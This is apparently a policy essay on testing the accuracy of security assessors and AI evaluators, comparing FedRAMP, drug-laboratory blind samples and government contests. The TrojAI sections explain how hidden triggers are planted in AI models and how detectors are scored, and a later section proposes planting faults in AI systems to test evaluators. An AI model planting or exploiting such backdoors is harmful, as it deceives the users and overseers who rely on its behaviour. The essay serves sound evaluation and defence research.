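A2LA, a nonprofit, checks firms against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies. A newcomer must first spend at least a year in A2LA's general cybersecurity programme. A2LA (2018) said this gives the firm time to mature its management system and gain experience of similar work.

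A firm that loses FedRAMP recognition can earn it back once. A second revocation is permanent under a rule that A2LA announced in 2023. A firm that has advised a company on a cloud service must wait two years before assessing that service, so that it isn't reviewing its own work.

Assessors must meet seven performance standards, most of which concern paperwork. They must submit complete, clear and correctly formatted documents on time and keep a record of who has handled the evidence. They must also resist pressure from the companies they assess. The standard closest to a hit rate requires "accurate and complete testing" but sets no figure. FedRAMP's staff would have to examine the service again themselves to check whether an assessor had met it.

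The two-assessment minimum addresses a different problem. In a February notice, FedRAMP (2026) said that some companies had paid for accreditation only to help sell their advice, although neither A2LA accreditation nor FedRAMP recognition tests a firm's ability to advise anyone. Buyers had apparently taken the credential as a sign of general expertise. The new minimum will remove firms that do no assessments, but buyers will learn little from it about the rest, because two assessments in two years would be too few to judge a firm by even if someone had checked both.

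### The four-hour practical test

Accreditation includes a practical test. A2LA's only supplier for it is the training company BCR Cyber, which gives each team four hours with a simulated cloud system. The team reads a shortened security plan, then looks for faults in 20 security controls (individual protections, such as a rule about who can log in). It can inspect documents, run tests and conduct interviews. The test began as an event in Baltimore, but by December 2021 teams could also take it by video call from up to five places, according to A2LA (2021).

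This is already close to a head-to-head comparison, because the organiser controls the target and presumably knows its faults, and every team gets the same amount of time. But the only public result is a certificate. BCR Cyber sells access to a database of individual assessors at $19.99 for 30 minutes. ChannelE2E's *BCR Cyber Launches 3PAO Personnel Database for Enhanced Cybersecurity Verification* describes the database as a way to confirm certifications and qualifications, and does not mention scores. A customer can find out that two assessors passed, but apparently not whether one found many more faults than the other.

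One good argument against publishing scores is that the test is so small. Suppose each of the 20 controls contains one fault, and a team would find 70% of faults like these in the long run. In a single sitting, chance would put its score between 10 and 18 about 97% of the time. A team with a long-run rate of 60% would get many of the same scores. The exercise could usually separate evaluators A and B in the earlier example, whose hit rates were 70% and 30%, but it could not reliably rank two fairly good teams. To do that, BCR Cyber would need many more faults or the combined results of several sittings.

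Teams also know they are being tested, so they may look harder during the four-hour exam than over several weeks of work for a paying client.

FedRAMP's experience suggests that the test and the accreditation have not been enough to ensure good assessments. In a proposal to revise the assessor requirements, FedRAMP described a persistent problem with work that fell below its standards for documentation and for accurate, complete testing. As a result, companies had to resubmit their security packages several times. The assessors came from accredited firms, and both senior and junior staff had to pass the BCR Cyber exercise. The proposal gives no numbers, and untidy documents may have caused more of the resubmissions than missed faults did.

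One proposed remedy was a separate exam for penetration testers, who try to break into a computer system with the owner's permission. Each candidate would attack a simulated network with a standard set of tools and report on five controls. The contents would vary from person to person, which makes it harder to cheat by sharing answers but also means that two testers' results are not strictly comparable. An organiser could address this by giving a group of testers the same new target on the same day.

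The assessors also had complaints, mainly about the cost of training. The same proposal would have cut their required annual training from 32 hours to 24 and dropped the certification requirement for junior staff, in return for more structured training inside each firm. That may well be a sensible trade, but FedRAMP had no measure of how many faults assessors were missing, so it would have struggled to tell whether the lighter requirements had done any harm.

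### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation into how FedRAMP came to approve it, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The claims about what the assessors said in private come from a former FedRAMP reviewer, and one of the two assessment firms disputes them.

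Microsoft first hired Coalfire to assess GCC High and later replaced it with Kratos. The Justice Department reviewed the product itself, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. When the application reached FedRAMP that April, the reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft found the request too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with the email service, Exchange Online. Years later, they still lacked the detail they wanted on even that service.

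Coalfire and Kratos both recommended Microsoft's GCC High despite being unable to vet it fully, according to a former reviewer whom ProPublica cited in a follow-up article in April. The reviewer said that in 2020 both firms told FedRAMP privately that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on concerns that they were unwilling to raise with their clients or include in official reports.

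FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos's later work and thought the company should have pushed Microsoft harder. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to a loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions but still could not tell how well the system protected its data. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's John Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings that Justice and the assessor had already made.

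A new director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". By then several agencies depended on the product, and the team concluded that refusing to authorise it would disrupt them. FedRAMP authorised it on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

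Microsoft rejects the criticism. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". He added that approvals routinely come with a list of items still to fix. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had always responded to requests and knew of no private warnings from its assessors. Kratos "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams, and it did not consider its discussions with FedRAMP a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond.

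GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but it said that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. It also said that an assessor with doubts should record them as a formal finding so that the company can fix the problem. That procedure is better, but GSA's answer does not explain why FedRAMP also needed to invite private comments.

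If the former reviewer's account is right, the assessors knew something was wrong and left it out of their official conclusions. A test of skill would not have caught this. The hit rate that matters to the agency is $h \times r$, where $h$ is the evaluator's hit rate and $r$ is the chance that it reports a flaw it has found. If evaluator A reported only half of what it found when a client was paying, its effective hit rate would fall from 70% to 35%. The chance that a flaw remained after its clean report would rise from 23% to 39%, almost as high as evaluator B's 41%. Only a test hidden inside ordinary paid work would measure $h$ and $r$ together.

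Microsoft had also unintentionally had two firms assess much the same system. The second firm's recommendation added much less than it seemed to, because Microsoft was paying both firms and both were reportedly missing the same information. Anyone comparing their official conclusions would probably still have been reassured that two independent firms agreed. A government organising a comparison would have to make sure evaluators could get the information they needed, and would want them to state formally what they could not examine.

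Bergin told ProPublica that if FedRAMP chooses the auditors and then refuses to accept their answers, that is not Microsoft's problem, and that FedRAMP should have taken its doubts to Kratos. He had a reasonable point, because a list of approved auditors is of little use to agencies if the auditors' answers don't settle such questions. FedRAMP was still right to do its own review, because accreditation had never established how much Kratos would find or report in a system of this size.

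However, checking products itself takes FedRAMP a lot of staff time. It now has roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Spending 480 hours on each of the 100 or so products in the new pipeline would take about 48,000 hours, or a full year's work for everyone at FedRAMP. Most products are much simpler than GCC High, so this overstates the burden. Even so, FedRAMP can repeat only a small share of its assessors' work, and it would get more from that effort if it chose the cases at random and recorded what each assessor missed.

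### The price list that FedRAMP dropped

A federal law requires FedRAMP to review the costs of independent assessments regularly. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* explained that the agency can't see these costs because cloud companies hire the assessors under private contracts. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed that cloud companies confidentially report the cost and hours of each assessment to it.

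Under a companion proposal, FedRAMP would have required each assessor to show a clear pricing structure on its website, along with positive statements from at least three recent customers. Cloud companies would have had to publish general prices for their own services too. FedRAMP apologised that it could not host reviews of assessors.

FedRAMP dropped both plans within weeks. Its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), published on 18 February, reported 48 comments from 30 commenters, who objected mainly that the figures were proprietary and unrelated to security. Some warned that companies might disguise or falsify the figures. Others argued that assessments differ so much in scope that nobody should compare their costs. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable and now has to rely on the little information that is already public.

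A week later FedRAMP abandoned the public price listing as well. Nearly all industry commenters had raised concerns about it, though nearly all commenting agencies had strongly welcomed it. The final rules, in FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026), require assessors to provide only a general description, contact details and the types of service they offer. Customer statements are optional. None of the notices that FedRAMP (2026) had listed by 1 December announced a return of the price listing.

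Prices alone would not have helped agencies much. Cloud companies choose the assessors, and a price list with no measure of quality might have steered them towards the cheapest. The customer statements could have misled agencies, because a company is likely to be pleased with an assessor that found little. The episode is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to publish hit rates. A weak assessor has more to lose from a low hit rate than from a published price, so the industry would probably object more strongly.

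The government's position was also weaker here than in the negotiations over GSA's AI clause, where it was buying the product and kept its right to test it. FedRAMP is not a party to the contract between a cloud company and its assessor, so the complaint that prices were not its concern had some merit. That complaint would be harder to make about skill, because FedRAMP uses these firms' findings in its own decisions. The objection about scope would also no longer apply if every assessor examined the same target under the same conditions.

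FedRAMP does run one common test, on the cloud companies themselves. It sends an emergency message to each company's security inbox and records who answers in time. FedRAMP's *Testing readiness unpacking the security inbox results* (2026) reports an overall response rate of 80% for the March test, with 93% of those who replied meeting the deadline. FedRAMP ran another test in July and has announced a third. An email costs almost nothing, while a simulated cloud system with hidden faults would cost far more. Still, the companies on FedRAMP's list evidently accept that they may have to take part in tests to stay on it.

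### Penetration testers in Britain and assessors of defence contractors

Britain's CHECK scheme puts more weight on individual skill. The National Cyber Security Centre uses it to approve companies for penetration testing of government systems and critical infrastructure. Test leaders must have passed a demanding practical exam in which they find and exploit weaknesses in a purpose-built network. This exam is closer to red-teaming an AI model than the BCR Cyber exercise for assessors is, because candidates have to make an attack work, whereas a FedRAMP assessor mostly judges whether protections meet written requirements.

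The public body that owns the system normally hires the CHECK company and has good reason to want the weaknesses found, although the manager responsible for the system might privately prefer a short report. But the exam sets only a minimum standard. It shows that a team leader could find planted weaknesses on the day of the exam, and a department choosing between two approved companies has no published hit rates to compare.

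The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is more like FedRAMP. Many defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information need an outside assessor to check them against 110 security requirements every three years, and the contractor chooses and pays the assessor. An assessment firm must pass a government inspection of its network, and its assessors must complete training and pass exams. These checks test whether the firm can protect its clients' data and whether its staff know the rules, but they don't measure how often it passes a contractor that should have failed. The Pentagon's own assessors may re-examine a certified contractor, and their result overrides the earlier one. If they re-examined a random sample of certified contractors and recorded which firm had certified each, the Pentagon could estimate a rough error rate for the busier firms without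 having to plant flaws.

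## Hidden test samples for federal drug-testing laboratories

Federal agencies buy drug tests for their employees. Along with the employees' urine, they send the laboratories a few samples whose contents they already know, disguised as ordinary specimens. This blind test measures what a laboratory does on a normal working day. In an open test, the laboratory knows which samples are tests but not what they contain, much as FedRAMP's assessors know they are being examined. The government uses both kinds, and a 1985 study gives a good idea of what open tests alone would miss.

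### The 1985 study

In *Crisis in Drug Testing*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. These clinics treat heroin addiction with methadone, a substitute drug, and test whether patients are taking it and staying off other drugs. The researchers had samples of known content sent to the laboratories as if they came from patients.

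| Drug | Samples with the drug that laboratories got wrong | Samples without the drug that laboratories got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

Each range runs from the best laboratory to the worst, so the table doesn't give the average error. For cocaine, the best laboratory caught every sample and the worst caught none. Clean reports from the worst laboratory were therefore no evidence that a patient hadn't used cocaine, but a clinic that relied on them might have concluded that its patients were doing well.

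False alarms were mostly less common, but one laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that contained none. Nearly all the clinics' patients were supposed to be taking methadone, so the laboratory may have been reporting what it expected to find.

The laboratories did better on samples they knew to be tests, and Hansen and colleagues concluded that they took more care with those than with routine work. Open tests run by professional bodies at about the same time also gave flattering results. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% among some 350 laboratories in one voluntary programme and 94.9% among 465 in another. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in either. The laboratories and samples differed from CDC's, so the gap between the two sets of figures is not an exact measure of the effect of hiding a test. But a buyer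 who saw only the open results would have had no reason to suspect that some laboratories were missing every cocaine sample.

A gap like this can arise without cheating. A laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it to its most experienced analyst, run it twice and have a supervisor check the result. These are all good practices, but a laboratory with hundreds of routine samples may not follow them for each one.

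### The government as a customer

The armed forces had already had problems with their own laboratories. In October 1983 the Army's Deputy Surgeon General asked a panel to examine whether results from the Army and Air Force laboratories were good enough to use as legal evidence, according to the U.S. Army's *The Einsel Commission Report*.

Civilian agencies faced the same question after 1986, when President Reagan ordered them to set up drug testing for employees in sensitive jobs. A false positive could end a federal career and lead to a lawsuit against the agency. In 1987 Congress required the testing to follow scientific standards from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which would also certify laboratories.

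*Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot study that helped to design the checks. Fifty commercial laboratories volunteered to analyse urine samples, some drug-free and others with drugs added at levels typical of casual use. The organisers sent some samples openly and others blind. HHS published its first Mandatory Guidelines in April 1988, and the Department of Transportation (DOT) based its own rules on them later that year. DOT's rules also cover private employers, because they require tests for safety-sensitive jobs such as driving trucks and flying aircraft.

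A laboratory that wants either kind of work has to join the National Laboratory Certification Program. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), part of HHS, oversees the program, and SAMHSA's *Certified Laboratory List* directs applicants to an office at RTI, a nonprofit research institute. Federal agencies alone test about 275,000 urine specimens a year. Certification gives laboratories access to a large, steady market, whereas the Pentagon's pool of AI testers offered its members only a chance to bid. Laboratories therefore have a strong reason to accept the checks.

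### Open samples every quarter

SAMHSA's current *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), which took effect in February 2024, require an applicant laboratory to pass three consecutive sets of open samples and an inspection before it can test any federal employee's urine. After that, it receives a new set every quarter.

To pass, a laboratory must:

- report no false positives;
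- get at least 90% of all the drug samples right, and at least 80% for each drug;
- measure at least 80% of concentrations to within 20% of the reference value, or within two standard deviations if that is wider;
- make no measurement that is off by more than 50%.

For a certified laboratory, the percentages apply to the combined results of two consecutive quarters. Similar pass marks apply to detecting tampering, such as adding a chemical to hide a drug or handing in something other than human urine.

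The organiser sends laboratories different sets of samples in a given quarter, but over a calendar year every laboratory analyses essentially the same samples. This makes it harder for laboratories to compare answers during a quarter and still lets the organiser compare their results fairly at the end of the year. An organiser of tests for AI evaluators could do the same by giving each firm the same ten targets over a year in a different order. This would work less well if evaluators shared what they found, since a firm could then prepare for a target that a competitor had already examined.

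Laboratories must handle open samples as they would an employee's, "to the greatest extent possible". This is hard to enforce because an inspector reading the records later may not be able to tell whether an analyst was unusually careful.

### Blind samples among the real ones

Each federal agency must also send blind samples equal to at least 3% of the specimens it expects to collect in a year, up to 400. About 75% should be free of drugs, 15% should contain one or more, and 10% should show signs of tampering.

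Suppose an agency collects 1,000 specimens a year. It buys 30 blind samples from a supplier, which has tested each one to confirm its contents. The person who collects the employees' urine seals each blind sample in the usual pair of bottles, fills in the usual form and invents a donor's initials for the label. The collector marks the sample as blind on a copy that goes only to the medical review officer, the doctor who checks results for the agency. The collector then tries to scatter the 30 among real specimens over the year, because 30 arriving together would look suspicious.

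If the laboratory reports an unexpected result for a blind sample, the review officer first asks the laboratory whether it made a mistake, then checks with the supplier and the collector, because the sample itself may have been wrong. If no obvious explanation turns up, the officer must notify the agency and HHS, which investigates and reports back on any corrective action.

This would quickly expose a laboratory that did no work and reported everything as negative, because it would be wrong on about seven of the agency's 30 blind samples. A mediocre laboratory is harder to catch. Only four or five of the 30 contain drugs, and a laboratory that finds 70% of such samples would get five out of five about 17% of the time. One that finds 90% would do so 59% of the time, so a single agency can learn little from a perfect year about which kind of laboratory it has.

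Combining agencies' results would help a lot. Three per cent of 275,000 is 8,250 blind samples, of which about 1,240 would contain drugs. The true number is probably lower because of the cap on large agencies. If the samples were spread evenly, a dozen laboratories would each get up to about 100 drug-positive ones, enough to tell a 70% hit rate from a 90% one with confidence. The blind samples are also fairly easy. Their drug concentrations must be 1.5 to 2 times the level at which the first test should flag a specimen, so a laboratory could do well on them and still struggle with specimens close to the limit.

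The laboratory must also add at least one hidden sample of its own to every batch that goes through the first test, a control that looks to its analysts like a real specimen. This costs very little, but the laboratory's own management arranges it, so it is better at catching careless analysts than careless managers.

### What happens to a laboratory that fails

At least two inspectors visit each laboratory three months after certification and at least every six months after that. Each inspector reviews the laboratory's procedures and records independently.

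A certified laboratory that falls short gets a set period, such as 5 or 30 working days, to explain the problem and show that it has fixed it. HHS may order a special inspection or extra samples. It can then take no further action, suspend the certification, or revoke it, depending on how serious the problem was. HHS can also suspend a laboratory immediately to protect the government or its employees. The guidelines list a false positive on a real employee's test as one of the grounds for considering revocation.

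A laboratory that loses its certification must stop testing federal specimens. Its name goes into the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and anyone can ask for the written notice explaining the decision. The laboratory can ask for a review and can normally reapply, but it has to start over with three new sets of samples. This system is tougher than FedRAMP's, mainly because HHS can act on a measured result, such as a report of cocaine in a sample that contained none, without having to argue about the quality of the laboratory's work.

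Every year the government runs what is close to a head-to-head comparison of drug-testing laboratories, but the public sees much less of the results than HHS does. The monthly list of certified laboratories gives names and addresses but no scores, so an agency can't use it to choose the most accurate laboratory.

The list has also become short. SAMHSA counted 18 laboratories in April 2026, and its *Current List of HHS-Certified Laboratories and Instrumented Initial Testing Facilities* had 14 in July. Two of the 14 test only for the Department of Veterans Affairs or the Department of Defense. No laboratory was certified in July to test saliva, which the guidelines have allowed since 2020. The laboratories that left include two LabCorp sites, which withdrew voluntarily. Omega Laboratories suspended its own certification in March, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Refreshes Federal Drug Testing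 Lab Directory* (2026). None of these notices includes a reason, and large companies close sites for many commercial reasons, so it would be wrong to blame the testing. Still, a buyer that sets a measured standard has to consider how many suppliers will want to meet it.

### Did accuracy improve?

The best evidence comes from the transport industry. The Department of Transportation (DOT) used to require employers, or the companies that ran testing for them, to send in blind samples under a fictitious donor's name. It reduced the number over the years as results stayed good, and in January 2017 it proposed ending the requirement. DOT's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) argued that the burden "may not be cost-beneficial". In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2017) that November, DOT again cited as its main evidence that blind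 samples had not turned up one false positive in more than 25 years. The requirement ended on 1 January 2018, although federal agencies must still send blind samples for their own employees.

Twenty-five years without a false positive is impressive next to the 1985 results, in which some laboratories reported amphetamines in over a third of the samples that had none. But it is hard to say how much of the change came from hidden samples. The guidelines also require a two-step test. The laboratory first screens each specimen with a quick test, then confirms any positive with mass spectrometry, a more precise method that identifies molecules by their mass. It may report a drug only if both tests find it. Let the two steps detect a drug that is present with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, and wrongly report an absent one with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$. If their errors are independent,

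$$\text{hit rate} = h_1 h_2, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = f_1 f_2$$

The following figures are invented but plausible. If the initial test detects 95% of drug-positive specimens and the confirmation test detects 98%, with false alarm rates of 5% and 0.1%, the two together detect about 93% and raise a false alarm once in 20,000 drug-free specimens. Confirmation alone could therefore explain most of the fall in false positives. The programme deserves credit for requiring confirmation, but the fall does not show that blind samples made analysts more careful.

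Confirmation makes missed drugs slightly more common. DOT's 25-year record concerns false positives, so it doesn't show that laboratories stopped missing drugs. Missed drugs were the more widespread failure in 1985, and blind samples are most useful for finding them because nobody complains about a false negative, while an employee who gets a false positive will complain and can have the second bottle tested elsewhere. If DOT wanted to save money, it could have dropped most of the drug-free blind samples and kept the ones with drugs in them.

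Certification also changed which laboratories do the work. The 1985 study covered laboratories that served methadone clinics, and many weak ones would never have passed the three sets of open samples required for certification. Average performance could have risen a great deal because those laboratories were no longer in the market. For an agency buying tests, this is nearly as good as improvement within individual laboratories, but it would mean that the open samples contributed more to the rise than the blind samples did. There was no comparison group of similar laboratories outside the programme to settle the question.

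Certified laboratories receive quarterly test samples and have received blind ones for decades. A National Workrights Institute paper publicised by NORML (2012), which campaigns to legalise marijuana, therefore goes too far in saying that their accuracy "has never been tested". The paper also said that the rules allowed mistakes on 10% of certification samples, which leaves out an important distinction. At least under the present rules, a laboratory may miss up to 10% of the drug samples, but a single false positive fails it. The critics would have a better case if they asked HHS to publish each laboratory's results on blind samples.

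Agencies once had to send blind samples equal to 10% of their specimens, and there were six rounds of open samples a year. HHS later reduced these to 3% and four rounds. It is reasonable to check suppliers with a good record less often, but a buyer that stops checking altogether can no longer tell when their performance declines.

### Blind tests for AI evaluators

The gap between open and blind results should worry anyone planning a comparison of AI evaluators, because an evaluator has the same reasons as a laboratory to put its best people on a job it knows is a test. A head-to-head comparison announced in advance would mostly measure what each firm can do at its best. A firm that does very well with its three strongest red-teamers may send someone else to the next agency.

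Hiding a test from a urine laboratory is much easier than hiding one from an AI evaluator. A blind urine sample costs little to make, its supplier can confirm its contents chemically, and it arrives in the same kind of bottle as real samples. The laboratory never talks to the donor. An AI evaluator may spend weeks on a system, question the developer's engineers and look up what other people have found in the same model, so an agency that wanted to test the evaluator with an invented product might also have to invent a developer.

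The share of hidden jobs would also have to be much higher. An agency that ordered 30 evaluations a year and made 3% of them fake would run about one hidden job a year. If it rotated among ten evaluators, each would get a hidden job about once a decade. But one target can hold 20 planted flaws, while a urine sample is usually tested for only a few things. A single hidden job could therefore reveal as much about an evaluator as a year of blind samples from a small agency reveals about a laboratory, although 20 flaws in one system are less informative than one flaw in each of 20 systems.

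Drug-free samples are even harder to imitate, because nobody can certify that a large language model has no flaws. Three-quarters of the blind samples contain no drugs, and the supplier can verify this. An agency testing AI evaluators would have to follow up unexpected reports much as the review officer does, by asking the evaluator to reproduce the finding and then checking with whoever prepared the target that the planted flaws still worked.

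An easier approach would copy the control sample that laboratories hide in each batch. Before an agency hands over a test copy of the caseworkers' assistant for a genuine evaluation, it could add a few faults. It might give the assistant access to a folder of applicants' records it should not be able to open, or add an outdated benefits rule to the documents it uses. These faults take hours to prepare, whereas training a flaw into a model, as government research contests have done, takes far more work. Because the evaluator would be doing a real job for a real client, its report would reflect both what it found and what it was willing to write down, the combination that was in doubt with Microsoft's GCC High.

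The agency would need to keep the list of planted faults from both the developer and the evaluator, and remove every planted fault before anyone used the system. Evaluators might still spot some of the faults by comparing the test copy with the version on sale. It would be fair to tell evaluators in the contract that any job may contain planted faults, just as laboratories know that some of their samples are blind. That warning does little harm if evaluators can't tell which jobs or faults are involved, since their safest response is to look carefully every time.

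This method works only for the parts of a system that the agency can change, such as permissions, instructions and documents. It would not test whether an evaluator can find a dangerous behaviour in the model itself. For that, the agency would need a specially prepared model, or a second evaluator to check the first one's work, as regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat did with pollution auditors. A repeat check does not have to be hidden from the first evaluator, who has already finished, but it is only as reliable as the second evaluator.

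## Government contests with planted flaws: TrojAI and the AI Cyber Challenge

To test whether evaluators can find a dangerous behaviour in a model, an agency needs a model with one planted in it. Two US research agencies have paid for large numbers of test targets with planted flaws. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ranked rival teams on how well their software detected hidden faults in thousands of AI models. DARPA, its Pentagon counterpart, planted security flaws in ordinary software and ranked rival AI systems on how well they found and repaired them. The organisers could calculate hit rates because they had created the flaws and so knew most of the right answers.

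### Hidden triggers and sealed tests

A trojan in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. For example, someone training a model to read street signs could add a small yellow square to some pictures of stop signs and label those pictures as speed limits. The model would read ordinary signs correctly, so it would pass ordinary tests, but it would mistake any stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit. A buyer who doesn't know about the square is unlikely to discover the trojan by trying out pictures.

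IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020, with NIST running the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), reports 19,264 models across more than two dozen rounds, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from small malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. The organisers also had about 28,000 models left over. Some were spares and others missed the accuracy standard, so planting a convincing flaw evidently takes many attempts.

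In each round, teams received a training set of models and were told which ones had trojans. They used this set to build a detector, a program that examines a model and returns the probability that it has a trojan. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a single file. NIST ran it on machines with no internet access, using a test set the team had never seen. The score appeared on a public leaderboard, and the team could try again about every 12 hours.

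According to NIST, the leaderboard table listed only each team's best submission. The best result from thirty attempts partly reflects luck, so NIST kept a third "holdout" set to check whether teams had merely adapted to the test set by trial and error.

The organisers did not send the test models to the teams, because they wanted detectors that worked automatically and people could have examined the models by hand. Sending them would have been simpler for the teams, whose research software often needed its developers nearby to keep it running.

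### Cross-entropy and the ROC curve

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty for putting probability on the wrong answer. If a detector gives a model probability $p$ of having a trojan, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the model has one and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 per model. For a clean model, the penalty is 0.92 if the detector answers 0.6 and 4.61 if it answers 0.99, although both answers wrongly favor a trojan. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than constant guessing, even though it was better than chance at telling trojaned models from clean ones.

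The programme later switched to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. Suppose a detector gives three models with trojans scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The number of trojaned models it catches depends on the score at which the user raises an alarm.

| Alarm if the score is above | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
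| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one trojaned and one clean model, in which the trojaned model gets the higher score. There are nine pairs here, and the detector gets only one wrong, when it scores a clean model at 0.6 and a trojaned one at 0.4:

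$$\text{AUC} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of about 0.5.

An ordinary evaluation report gives only one point on such a curve. In the earlier example, evaluator B found fewer planted flaws than A but raised no false alarms. B may be less skilled, or it may be equally skilled but report only findings it is sure of. An organiser could tell the difference by asking both firms to list their doubtful findings too, with a confidence level for each. An agency would still want the hit rate and false alarms at the threshold the firm normally uses, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would choose.

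### Whether detectors held up from one round to the next

*TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, a notice on the first round, reports AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97 on the holdout set for the four teams that had met the target, and concludes that the teams had not collectively over-fitted the test set. But the ranking was less certain than the leaderboard suggested. The best team had a cross-entropy of 0.22 ± 0.10 and the second 0.28 ± 0.12, so even 100 models did not clearly separate them.

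Later scores also look good at first sight. Reese and colleagues list these AUCs for detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger, one of the two main approaches (a dash marks a missing score).

| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
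| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |
| Text summaries, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

Indiana was well behind Purdue on images, moved slightly ahead on sentiment in March, then dropped back in April on the same kind of task. One likely reason is that the organisers had cut the training set from 1,656 models to 48. An agency that chose its evaluator by the March results alone could have picked a team that did worse the next month.

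Purdue's steadier scores do not come from a single detector, because teams could rebuild their software for each round. To see whether detectors worked on other rounds' models, the testers ran entries from each of the three image rounds in the table on the models from the other two, and many did poorly. In December 2020, a team from the chip designer Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on that round's models but badly on those from August and February. SRI's entry was slightly worse on the December models and slightly better on the others, so which of the two ranked higher depended on the round used for testing. Detectors had improved somewhat by February, when Purdue and its partners had some that worked well on two of the rounds and reasonably well on the third.

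The holdout sets had not revealed this weakness because NIST had made them in the same way as the test sets, so scores on the two agreed. A buyer should therefore be wary of an evaluator's good score on fresh targets if the organiser built them in the same way as the practice ones.

The perfect scores in the 2024 language-model round were also fragile. The test set had only 12 models, and the organisers admitted a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Other researchers in the programme then ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. The 95% rule had excluded the flaws that were harder to detect. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

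False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because a model counted as "clean" if nobody had planted anything in it. But models learn accidental shortcuts in training, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit some of these much like a trojan. A detector that flagged one in a clean model would lose points even though the weakness was real.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models. This result favours hiring more than one evaluator, since firms with different methods may also miss different flaws.

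### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

TrojAI could not compare planted trojans with real ones, because Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in actual use. Software has plenty of real security flaws, so DARPA's contest is more useful for this comparison.

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the federal agency for health research. Each team built an AI system to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Many of its authors belonged to the winning team, but others came from the organisers and two rival teams, and all seven finalists could review drafts.

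The systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects taken from real software, 48 of which counted towards the score. Every team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The teams also had three unscored rehearsals, to reduce the risk of a technical fault spoiling the final. They competed under almost entirely common conditions, which took two years and more than 100 organisations to arrange.

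DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a flaw as something that makes the software crash. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that reliably caused the crash. A repair had to stop the crash without breaking the software's normal functions. The organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs, so a repair could fail on an input that its own team had not found.

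| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Repair | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report from the organisers | 0.5 to 1 |
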